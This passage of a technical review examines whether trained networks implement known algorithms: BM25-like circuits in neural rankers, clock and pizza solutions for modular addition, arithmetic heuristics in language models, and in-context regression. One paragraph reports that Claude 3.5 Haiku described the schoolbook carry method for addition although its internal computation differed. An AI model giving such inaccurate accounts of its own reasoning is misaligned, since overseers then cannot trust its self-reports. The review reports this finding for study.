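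In the last column, BM25 scores higher than the ranker partly because BM25 had chosen the ten candidates. The ranker therefore couldn't lift a relevant document from eleventh place or below, which is a large part of a second-stage ranker's job. When Vast and colleagues gave MiniLM the top 100 documents from BM25, it averaged 0.53 over ten collections, against 0.41 for BM25. BM25 still scored higher on one medical collection, by 0.52 to 0.50.

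The surrogate's own score is harder to explain away. Lu and colleagues point out that it reaches 88.4 percent of the ranker's nDCG, but random numbers already reach 69 percent. The surrogate therefore recovers about 63 percent of the ranker's improvement over random numbers. Because it ranks documents clearly worse than the ranker does, what it fails to explain probably includes useful information about relevance that the BM25 account leaves out. If the unexplained part had nothing to do with relevance, the surrogate should rank documents at least as well as the ranker.

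### The length test again

The appendix contradicts both the main text and itself on document length. In it, Lu and colleagues predict that attention to the matches will fall as irrelevant sentences accumulate, but then describe the rise they observe as expected. Their worked example of the circuit assumes a fall.

This matters for the surrogate because its matching score sums a query word's attention over *all* the words of the document. Since a head's total attention is fixed, a longer document tends to receive a larger share of it whether or not its words match. That could explain a rise in the summed score, but not the rise the appendix also reports for the matching word itself.

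If the appendix is right, adding irrelevant text lowers the ranker's score but raises the main component of the surrogate's score. The surrogate's score would then rise when it should fall, unless the regression gave some heads negative weights. BM25's length correction may exist somewhere in MiniLM, but these experiments haven't located it.

### The same ranker and two larger ones

Vast and colleagues compared MiniLM with two other cross-encoders, MonoBERT-base (110 million parameters, 12 layers) and MonoBERT-large (340 million parameters, 24 layers). They used four test sets based on MS MARCO, the dataset all three models had trained on, and six from other domains, including news, finance and Covid research.

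For MiniLM itself, their list of the ten most important heads is good independent support for the BM25 account. Eight of the ten are matching heads, while a random ten of the model's 144 heads would include about one.

All three models also follow the same broad sequence of steps. In the early and middle layers, information passes between the query and the document, and some heads attend strongly to a word's counterpart in the other text. The information then moves through the query words to the front marker, as already described for MiniLM. When Vast and colleagues blocked all information flow within and between the query and the document in every layer, all three models' rankings on the MS MARCO test sets fell to chance level.

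Vast and colleagues found that early heads match exact words and later heads match meaning, once the words' vectors reflect their context. This doesn't fit so neatly with the BM25 account, in which each matching head handles exact and related words together and judges similarity from the embeddings. Vast and colleagues' example of a meaning-matching head in MiniLM, head 9.2, is not in the published circuit. Path patching may have missed it because the experimenters tested related words by appending a single word, such as "Toronto", to the end of a document, and a word on its own has little context for such a head to use.

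The models differ more in how they build the final score. MiniLM refines the relevance signal in the query and document words, then moves it to the front marker within one to three layers. MonoBERT-large moves rawer signals to the marker over several layers and keeps refining them there. MonoBERT-base does some of both. A weighted sum of match signals is a plausible summary of MiniLM's last step, but it may suit MonoBERT-large less well, because that model processes the signals further after they reach the marker. None of these studies fitted the surrogate to either MonoBERT model.

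The rankers also respond differently to a change of domain. MiniLM relies on much the same components for finance questions as for medical ones. In the MonoBERT models, almost no component ranks among the most important one percent on all six outside collections. An investigator who used web searches to identify the important heads in MonoBERT-large might therefore have the wrong ones for a medical archive. Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM is consistent because it learned to copy the attention patterns of a larger network in its early training.

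### Signs of non-relevance

BM25 starts a document's score at zero and adds to it for each match. Vast and colleagues suspect that MiniLM does the reverse and responds to signs that a document is irrelevant.

The idea came from a masking experiment that blocked the query, the document and the separator markers from sending anything to the front marker in any layer, so the front marker could draw only on itself. The final classifier uses only that marker's vector, so the rankings should have fallen to chance. Instead, MiniLM kept about 80 percent of its nDCG, whereas a random order would have kept about 34 percent.

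The reason, which Vast and colleagues acknowledge, is that the masking leaks information about the text it was supposed to hide. They set the unwanted attention weights to zero only after each head had scaled its weights to sum to one, so the marker's remaining weight on itself still depends on the text. If the text receives 90 percent of the marker's attention, that weight is 0.1 after masking, and if the text receives only 20 percent, it is 0.8.

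In a follow-up, they switched off all other attention and set this weight by hand, moving it from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.14 for MonoBERT-large and 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, though MonoBERT-base's probability sometimes fell as the weight rose. A version of MiniLM trained on harder wrong answers predicted "relevant" at every setting. Vast and colleagues conclude that the marker's attention to the text mainly brings in evidence against the document, and that MiniLM predicts a higher probability of relevance when this attention brings in no such evidence.

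They ran this test on one query and one unrelated document. Any other pair would give the same curve, because no text reaches the marker once all other attention is off. But for the same reason, the curve describes a marker in isolation, which never occurs in normal use.

Evidence from the intact network is more persuasive. Four of MiniLM's heads (3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11) direct *more* attention between the query and the document when the document is irrelevant. They do this on both familiar and unfamiliar collections, and none belongs to the BM25 circuit.

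This doesn't refute the BM25 account, because rewarding matches and penalising their absence can come to the same thing. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of query word *i* and *mᵢ* the strength of its match, from 0 to 1. Then

$$\sum_i w_i m_i=\sum_i w_i-\sum_i w_i(1-m_i)$$

The procedure on the left side starts at zero and adds credit for each match. The one on the right starts at the maximum and subtracts for whatever is missing. Both put the documents for a given query in the same order, unless something stops the evidence from reaching the final layers. In that case, the first treats the document as irrelevant and the second treats it as relevant. Predicting how the ranker handles strange inputs would therefore require knowing which procedure it uses.

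### Repetition and broken axioms

Van Marken and Petcu (2025) independently checked the earlier patching result on TAS-B, the small bi-encoder, in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*. They found that the original code put the filler word in a different place from the one Chen and colleagues described. After they corrected this, three of the four heads still carried the term-frequency signal, but the fourth no longer did.

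They also explained why Chen and colleagues had found no important heads when removing query words. The removal had changed only 1,029 documents, about a tenth of the set, so most of the pairs consisted of two identical texts, and the result is little evidence about how TAS-B works.

Van Marken and Petcu then tested diminishing returns. They appended *K* copies of a query word to one version of a document and *K* + 1 copies to another, with a filler word to keep the lengths equal, and varied *K* from 1 to 10. The version with the extra copy scored *lower* in about 8 percent of pairs at *K* = 1 and in 39 percent at *K* = 10.

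They excluded these pairs before looking for diminishing returns. In the remaining pairs, the average effects of four heads rose along a logarithmic curve up to *K* = 5 and then fluctuated. That is some evidence of diminishing returns, though only for documents that already behave as the simpler axiom requires. It doesn't favour BM25 in particular. A logarithm keeps growing while BM25's curve levels off, and five points are hardly enough to tell the two curves apart.

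For verification, the excluded pairs are the more important result. BM25 guarantees that, at a fixed document length, one more occurrence of a word with a non-negative rarity weight never lowers the score. TAS-B breaks this guarantee, even though it has heads that track term frequency. Van Marken and Petcu caution that documents ending in a string of repeated words are unlike anything in the training data. The failures may therefore not show how the network treats ordinary text, but a guarantee against keyword stuffing would have to cover documents with repeated words. BM25's guarantee failed even on favourable queries, which Chen and colleagues had picked for their large response to an added word.

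Câmara and Hauff had already reported in 2020 that BERT breaks most of the retrieval axioms, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a ranker from the BERT family computes a formula built on them. Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is testing each axiom separately, because a ranker that weighs several heuristics together may break one when another outweighs it.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, since BM25 itself breaks one of the axioms, partly because of saturation. But it also makes the account harder to refute, because a passed axiom counts in its favour and a failed one doesn't count against it. A stricter test would check whether the surrogate breaks an axiom on the same pairs where BERT breaks it, but Lu and colleagues don't report one. Their reply also doesn't help much with TAS-B, where the two documents differ only in whether one word is a query word or a filler.

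### Rankers that start from large language models

Many newer rankers are large language models with some extra training. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) studies one of these, RankLLaMA-7B. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. This makes it easy to undo the training in one part of the network and see what is lost.

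On 50 queries, each with one relevant document and 99 random ones, the extra training raised nDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. Perlman and colleagues kept the trained MLPs in every layer but restored the original attention weights outside a six-layer window. Windows within layers 10 to 18 did best and recovered more than half of the gain.

They also measured how training had changed the heads' attention. The share going to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell after that. The share going from document words to query words rose in layers 8 to 22. Attention to exact matches mostly fell, especially from layer 11 on, the opposite of what one would expect if the ranker had learned to count query words.

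The fall may be weaker evidence against the BM25 account than it seems, because the measure also counts a word's attention to itself and to its repetitions within the same text as exact matches. When Perlman and colleagues counted only document words attending to the same word in the query, the change in attention correlated at 0.92 with the gain from training that part of the network. The original language model may also have already been good at spotting repeated words, leaving little for training to add.

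The result for rare words is also weaker than it seems. Perlman and colleagues set the threshold near the IDF of the 180th most frequent word, so "rare" covers almost everything except words like "the" and "of". A preference for such words is much cruder than a weight that rises steadily with rarity. The change in attention to rare words correlates at 0.92 with the gain from training, but that figure comes from overlapping windows of layers, which are far from independent. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. In a second version of the ranker, trained on whole documents, a similar band of layers mattered most, but the individual attention patterns differed.

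Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) studied the MLP layers of these rankers, using models derived from LLaMA, Mistral and Pythia. In *Hedonic Neurons*, they searched for groups of neurons whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. These groups tracked BM25 scores, IDF and the coverage of query words more closely than groups from ordinary clustering did. So MLPs can carry BM25-like signals, which makes it more of a concern that the MiniLM study left MLPs out. But Chowdhury and colleagues had trained only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14, and one of the three training targets was the share of query words that a document covers, so some classical signals were bound to turn up there.

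Earlier probing of ranking language models failed to recover the BM25 score, but this is only weak evidence against the BM25 account. MiniLM's output correlates with BM25 at only 0.42 to 0.46, so a probe for the BM25 score could easily fail on a ranker that computes a semantic variant of it.

### Which parts recur

| Part of the account | MiniLM | MonoBERT models | TAS-B | Language-model rankers |
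|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that detect exact matches | Yes, by two methods | Yes | Yes, three heads | Mixed: attention to exact matches mostly falls in training |
| Credit for related words | Yes | Yes, mostly in later layers | No test | No test |
| Diminishing returns for repetition | Yes | No test | Only in selected pairs | No test |
| Correction for length | Contradictory | No test | No test | No test |
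| Rarity weight | Yes, with edits that change the score | Decodable from BERT's embeddings | No test | More attention to all but the commonest words |
| One formula that predicts the scores | Correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 | No test | No test | No test |

Detecting matches between query and document is the part that recurs most reliably, but it is also the least specific to BM25, since almost any text-search formula begins with it. The features that would distinguish BM25 from its relatives have been tested directly in one or two small models at most. Vast and colleagues expect their sequence of steps to appear in newer encoders such as ModernBERT and DeBERTa, but they haven't checked, and they also left out rankers that pair an encoder with a decoder.

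Lu and colleagues report how an extra query word changes MiniLM's scores on average, but not how often it lowers them. Counting the decreases across their 10,000 test pairs would be a useful check and would need no new method.

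## When does training produce a known algorithm, and when a patchwork of rules?

When a ranker and BM25 disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody can say exactly what score a document should get. Addition is easier to check because every sum has one right answer. Arithmetic has provided both the clearest example of a known algorithm inside a trained network and some of the messiest substitutes for one.

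### Adding on a clock face

A clean example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock. The network took two numbers and an equals sign as input and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Training used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums.

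The network soon memorised the training sums, getting all of them right while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it gives each number an angle. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The embedding matrix stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

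$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

For 10 + 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 + 0.866 × 1 = 0.866, and the sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The angles add up to 390 degrees, but that is the same position as 30 degrees, so the network never has to subtract 12.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the sum's. The answer 1 gets 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

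On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy could change the result. The network avoids this by using several clocks that run at different speeds. The main network has five, on which adding one moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, each a 113th of a turn. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, for a total of 5. If all five clocks count equally, an answer that is one too high scores about −1.97, because four of them place it more than a quarter turn from the right answer and so give it a negative score.

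The evidence for this account is unusually good. Waves at the five speeds account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single clock, and replacing all 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the five speeds from the scores made the network worse than guessing. Keeping only the five speeds reduced its error on unseen sums by 70 percent, though that error was already tiny. The part of the scores that the account leaves out is therefore mostly noise.

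### What the training had to supply

Nanda and colleagues also varied the training to see when the clocks appear. The main requirement is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so that weights stay large only if they reduce the network's errors. The clocks formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network kept memorising and never learned to add.

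The amount of data mattered too. On a clock with 113 hours, the network learned to add straight away when it saw 60 percent of the sums or more, but with 20 percent or less it still hadn't learned after 40,000 passes. On a clock with 401 hours, 10 percent was too little, although that is about 16,000 examples, four times as many as were enough on the smaller clock. So the share of the addition table that the network sees seems to matter more than the number of examples. The share needed also varied with the size of the clock, since 20 percent was enough for 401 hours but too little for 113.

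For addition modulo 53, the usual weight decay failed to make the network learn the algorithm, but five times as much worked. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorising only 2,809 sums incurs little penalty from weight decay, so the decay must be stronger to make memorising the worse option.

They concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the clocks. Later work, including *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), looked for similar procedures in other mathematical groups.

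### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the architecture appeared to produce a different algorithm. The clock procedure multiplies one input by another, which is awkward for a network built mostly from weighted sums. An attention head can do it because it multiplies a token's information by a weight that depends on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by freezing the attention weights at a constant value, then trained the network to add on a clock with 59 hours, which it still learned to do perfectly.

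They called its procedure the Pizza, and the one that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. On the twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, half the 30-degree angle of the right answer. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, and the network only has to find which slice contains the midpoint.

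This requires doubling an angle, which absolute values can approximate because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can together compute an absolute value. In the example, the approximation gives an angle of about 27 degrees instead of 30, and 1 o'clock is still the nearest hour.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If the two numbers lie opposite each other, such as 3 and 9, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although one sum is 12 and the other is 8. In general the score is

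$$\left|\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\right|\cos(x+y-z)$$

where *z* is the angle of the candidate answer. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

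"The Clock and the Pizza" varied how much of the real attention the network kept, from none to all. Below a threshold, most trained networks learned the Pizza algorithm, and above it most learned the Clock algorithm. The threshold was higher for wider networks, perhaps because width helps the MLP more than it helps attention.

Zhong and colleagues report in an appendix that, among one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 percent had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 percent. These low shares are their least encouraging result for anyone hoping to find known algorithms. In some of the networks that failed the test, the embeddings formed lines or tangled curves, which they left for later study.

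Two papers from 2025 argue that this variety is largely superficial. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined neurons instead of embeddings, in networks of up to four layers. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, most of the networks kept their perfect accuracy. They describe all the solutions as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each speed narrows the answer to a set of likely numbers, and the right answer is the number in every set.

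Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the original Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released and found that its neurons start from the same filled disc as the Pizza network's. After studying hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock, as first described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

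The Pizza and Clock networks still differ in some ways. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much a network's score for the right answer depends on the gap between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). Their Pizza scored 0.17 and their Clock 0.85. Two networks can share a general plan and still fail on different inputs, so anyone trying to bound their errors needs the details. Specialists still disagree about what even a one-layer network does on a task with only a few thousand possible inputs.

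### Why circles at all

Waves can add numbers, but that doesn't explain why training finds them, a question several groups took up in 2026. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a lottery in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of speeds, the speeds compete during training, and the one with the best start tends to win. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with only one neuron can settle on a mixture instead, so the clean result depends partly on having many neurons.

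The circles do appear in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on sums given as pictures and found that it used the same trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) changes the architecture to remove some of a network's freedom to memorise, in the expectation that the network will then skip the memorising phase.

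### Arithmetic in language models

A language model's training text includes arithmetic only incidentally. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a model still learns an algorithm for it. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Researchers tested which of the model's components mattered for arithmetic by replacing each component's values with its values from an unrelated problem. The components that mattered formed a circuit that reproduced 96 percent of the model's performance. In this circuit, a few attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5 percent, were enough to do this.

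Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. No neuron determines the answer alone, but their combined effects give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

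Two ablations support the account. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums their rule covers by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95 percent, and lowered it less on other sums. Switching off neurons of several types that all apply to a given sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots of its training, switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined. The rules were present in the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one.

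Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

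*C* is a fitted matrix that turns these nine quantities into one of the model's internal vectors. The circle of period 10 records the last digit, and the circle of period 2 records whether the number is even.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses a helix-shaped representation of numbers to add. It gives the model a sum with a wrong first number, then patches in the vector for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix fit was worse on some other tasks, including whole-number division, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

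That is good evidence that the model encodes numbers as helices, but the evidence that it adds them with the Clock algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 take in helices for *a* and *b* and output a helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that the MLPs compute this output using trigonometric identities, which is what would make the procedure the Clock, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate this step.

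The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 follows a wave of period 10, and one that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2. Such neurons resemble separate rules when examined one at a time and a helix when fitted together. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of a larger mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several. Neither group rules out a mixture, and tests on sums of two small numbers are unlikely to distinguish the two accounts.

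Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, seems to use a mixture of methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. A second path works like a lookup table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the first path narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

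When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the procedure taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. People explain addition this way in the texts the model learned from, but the explanation doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of an embedded algorithm.

### The missing carry

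The school procedure for addition works for numbers of any length because it carries. When a column adds up to 10 or more, a 1 moves to the next column, which can cause further carries in the columns after it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that any method of adding long numbers needs the carry, so circuits that leave it out may be incidental to the model's actual computation. Earlier researchers had decoded carries from a model's internal vectors without showing that the model uses them.

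The errors models make are consistent with this doubt. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on long additions and found that all of them did poorly as the numbers grew. In most mistakes, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Together, these two kinds of mistake made up 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

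Errors on close carries mostly behaved as if they were independent. If each close carry goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2 percent and *n* is 50, that probability is 36 percent. A rough estimate of size can confuse 9 with 10, which a program that carries would not do.

Training can produce a proper carry, though. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the position of each space to hold the carry into the next digit. According to the paper, large models fail to do the same because their training data never forced them to.

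Some evidence also suggests that large models are more orderly than a bag of rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Researchers had expected it to count round a circle of twelve for months and seven for weekdays. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as a reason to trust the model on untested sums, as long as the same circuit stays in use and controls the output. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which nobody has shown to hold beyond the cases examined. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified account of arithmetic in these models as an open problem.

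### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and around 2022 some proposed that the model runs a learning algorithm as it processes the prompt. They tested the idea on small transformers trained only on linear regression. Each prompt gives some pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) that follow a hidden rule *y* = *w* · *x*, then a new *x*, and the network must predict its *y*.

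The standard way of finding *w* is gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. From a starting guess of zero, one step with step size η gives

$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \text{so the prediction for } x \text{ is}\qquad \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

This has the form of an attention head. It compares the new *x* with each earlier *xᵢ* and uses the results to weight the *yᵢ*. An ordinary head also rescales its attention weights to sum to one, but this one doesn't. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues noted this similarity in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), and found that simplified transformers without the rescaling learned nearly the same weights in training.

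Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that full transformers use a faster method than gradient descent. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), for which *w* is 2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent guesses 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the error each time. A version of Newton's method, which squares the relative error at each step, guesses 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Fu and colleagues compared the predictions available after each layer of the transformer with the steps of both methods, and found that the predictions improved at a rate similar to Newton's method. This still only compares outputs, so on its own it is weaker evidence than the ablations in the modular addition network.

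Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) found that the best-matching algorithm depends on the network's depth and the noise in the data. When the *y* values are noisy, the network's predictions move closer to those of ridge regression, a classical method for noisy data. Noise may therefore change which known algorithm the network matches without necessarily preventing a match.

All of these networks were trained only on regression, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the results may not apply to models trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. This evidence weakens the claim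 that pretrained models learn in context by gradient descent, though they may still run a different learning algorithm.

### Orbits without gravity

A method that always adds correctly is at least *an* algorithm for addition, but in physics a network can predict well without having learned the law behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, a transformer trained to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. The researchers then used a small amount of further data to test how the model extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have easily picked up that the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance.

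Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would reproduce the forces a neural network predicted, and the one they found makes no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the result held for a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, so too little data is an unlikely explanation.

A network can predict a planet's orbit accurately without learning the law of gravity. The orbit is close to an ellipse, and five points determine an ellipse, so the network can extend the curve from the part it has seen. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* draws the same comparison and looks for the explanation in the network's inductive biases, the tendencies in its design that favour some solutions over others.

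### Which conditions matter, and does ranking meet them?

Researchers have suggested that training should recover a known algorithm when the task has one right answer, the training data covers the inputs, something pushes the weights towards simplicity, and the algorithm suits the architecture.

| Case | One right answer? | Coverage in training | Does the algorithm suit the network? | What training produced |
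|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | About a third of all sums | Yes | A nearly complete match, with disputes over detail |
| Regression in the prompt | Yes, apart from noise | Endless fresh problems | Yes | A close match in small, specially trained networks |
| Addition in language models | Yes | Patchy, and thin for long numbers | Partly, since carries pass through many digits | Wave codes, lookup tables and rough estimates |
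| Planetary orbits | Yes | Very large | Unclear | Accurate paths and a meaningless force law |
| Ranking | No | A tiny share of possible texts | Partly | Some of BM25's parts |

Having one right answer clearly isn't enough for training to produce a known algorithm, since the orbits had that too. Training on the full table isn't necessary, because a third of it was enough for addition modulo 113. In modular addition, pressure towards simple weights determined whether the network learned to add or memorised the answers, but nobody tested removing that pressure in the other cases. Architecture seems to influence which version of an algorithm appears more than whether one appears at all.

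The results fit fairly well with a simpler account, in which training tends towards the solution that scores best on the training data with the smallest weights. A known algorithm appears when it is that solution. In modular addition, the clock algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table of sums. For sums of small numbers in ordinary text, a few thousand rough rules do well enough, and lacking a carry step raises a model's loss on few of the texts. For orbits, curve fitting predicts the training data as well as the laws of physics do.

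Ranking fails the first condition. In MS MARCO, the collection that MiniLM trained on, annotators usually marked only one passage per query as relevant, though many of the unmarked passages are relevant too. Training therefore often penalises a ranker for scoring a relevant passage highly. Wrong labels don't always prevent a network from learning the correct rule, however. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular arithmetic with some of the answers deliberately wrong, and found that a network can learn the rule while also memorising the wrong answers. Weight decay could even make the network ignore the wrong answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also uses corrupted sums to study how the waves emerge.

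But when some sums in the training data are mislabeled, the correct rule still predicts all the other labels perfectly, whereas no formula predicts relevance that well. Training also can't cover more than a tiny fraction of all possible queries and documents. The pressure towards simple weights is probably weak, because developers usually fine-tune rankers for a few passes rather than thousands. Only the architecture favors BM25, because attention can easily turn repeated words into a saturating count and the embedding matrix has room for a table of word rarity.

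The larger obstacle is that BM25 isn't the best solution to the training task. Given the same candidates, MiniLM ranks documents better on average than BM25, so further training would push a ranker that had learned BM25 exactly away from the formula. Deleting everything outside the algorithm made the modular addition network's answers slightly better, but replacing MiniLM with its BM25-like surrogate made the rankings clearly worse. The unexplained remainder in a ranker is there because it improves the rankings, so longer or cleaner training can't be expected to remove it.

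## How can a recognised algorithm give false confidence?

Two research teams, publishing in 2023 and 2024, analysed a network that had learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group, a family of tasks that includes clock addition. Each team recognised a piece of known mathematics in the network and supported the finding with experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the two proposed mechanisms are inconsistent. At least one team therefore had convincing evidence for a mechanism the network doesn't use.

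A recognised algorithm can mislead people in three ways. Another algorithm may fit the network just as well, the match may fail on untested inputs, and readers who see a familiar name may check less carefully.

### What the causal test can rule out

The interchange test from causal abstraction is the strictest of the usual experiments. In both the algorithm and the network, it replaces an intermediate value computed from a base input with the corresponding value computed from a source input. The example below simplifies a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

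The input is two pairs of symbols, each 0 or 1. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results. The network has four neurons,

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

and answers "yes" when *y* = |(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄)| is zero.

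With 1,1,0,1 as the base input, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input 1,0,0,0, the left pair doesn't match. If we insert that fact into the algorithm's run on the base, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". If we copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source into the network's run on the base, *y* = |1 − 1| = 0, which also means "yes". The two answers are the same for all 256 combinations of base and source.

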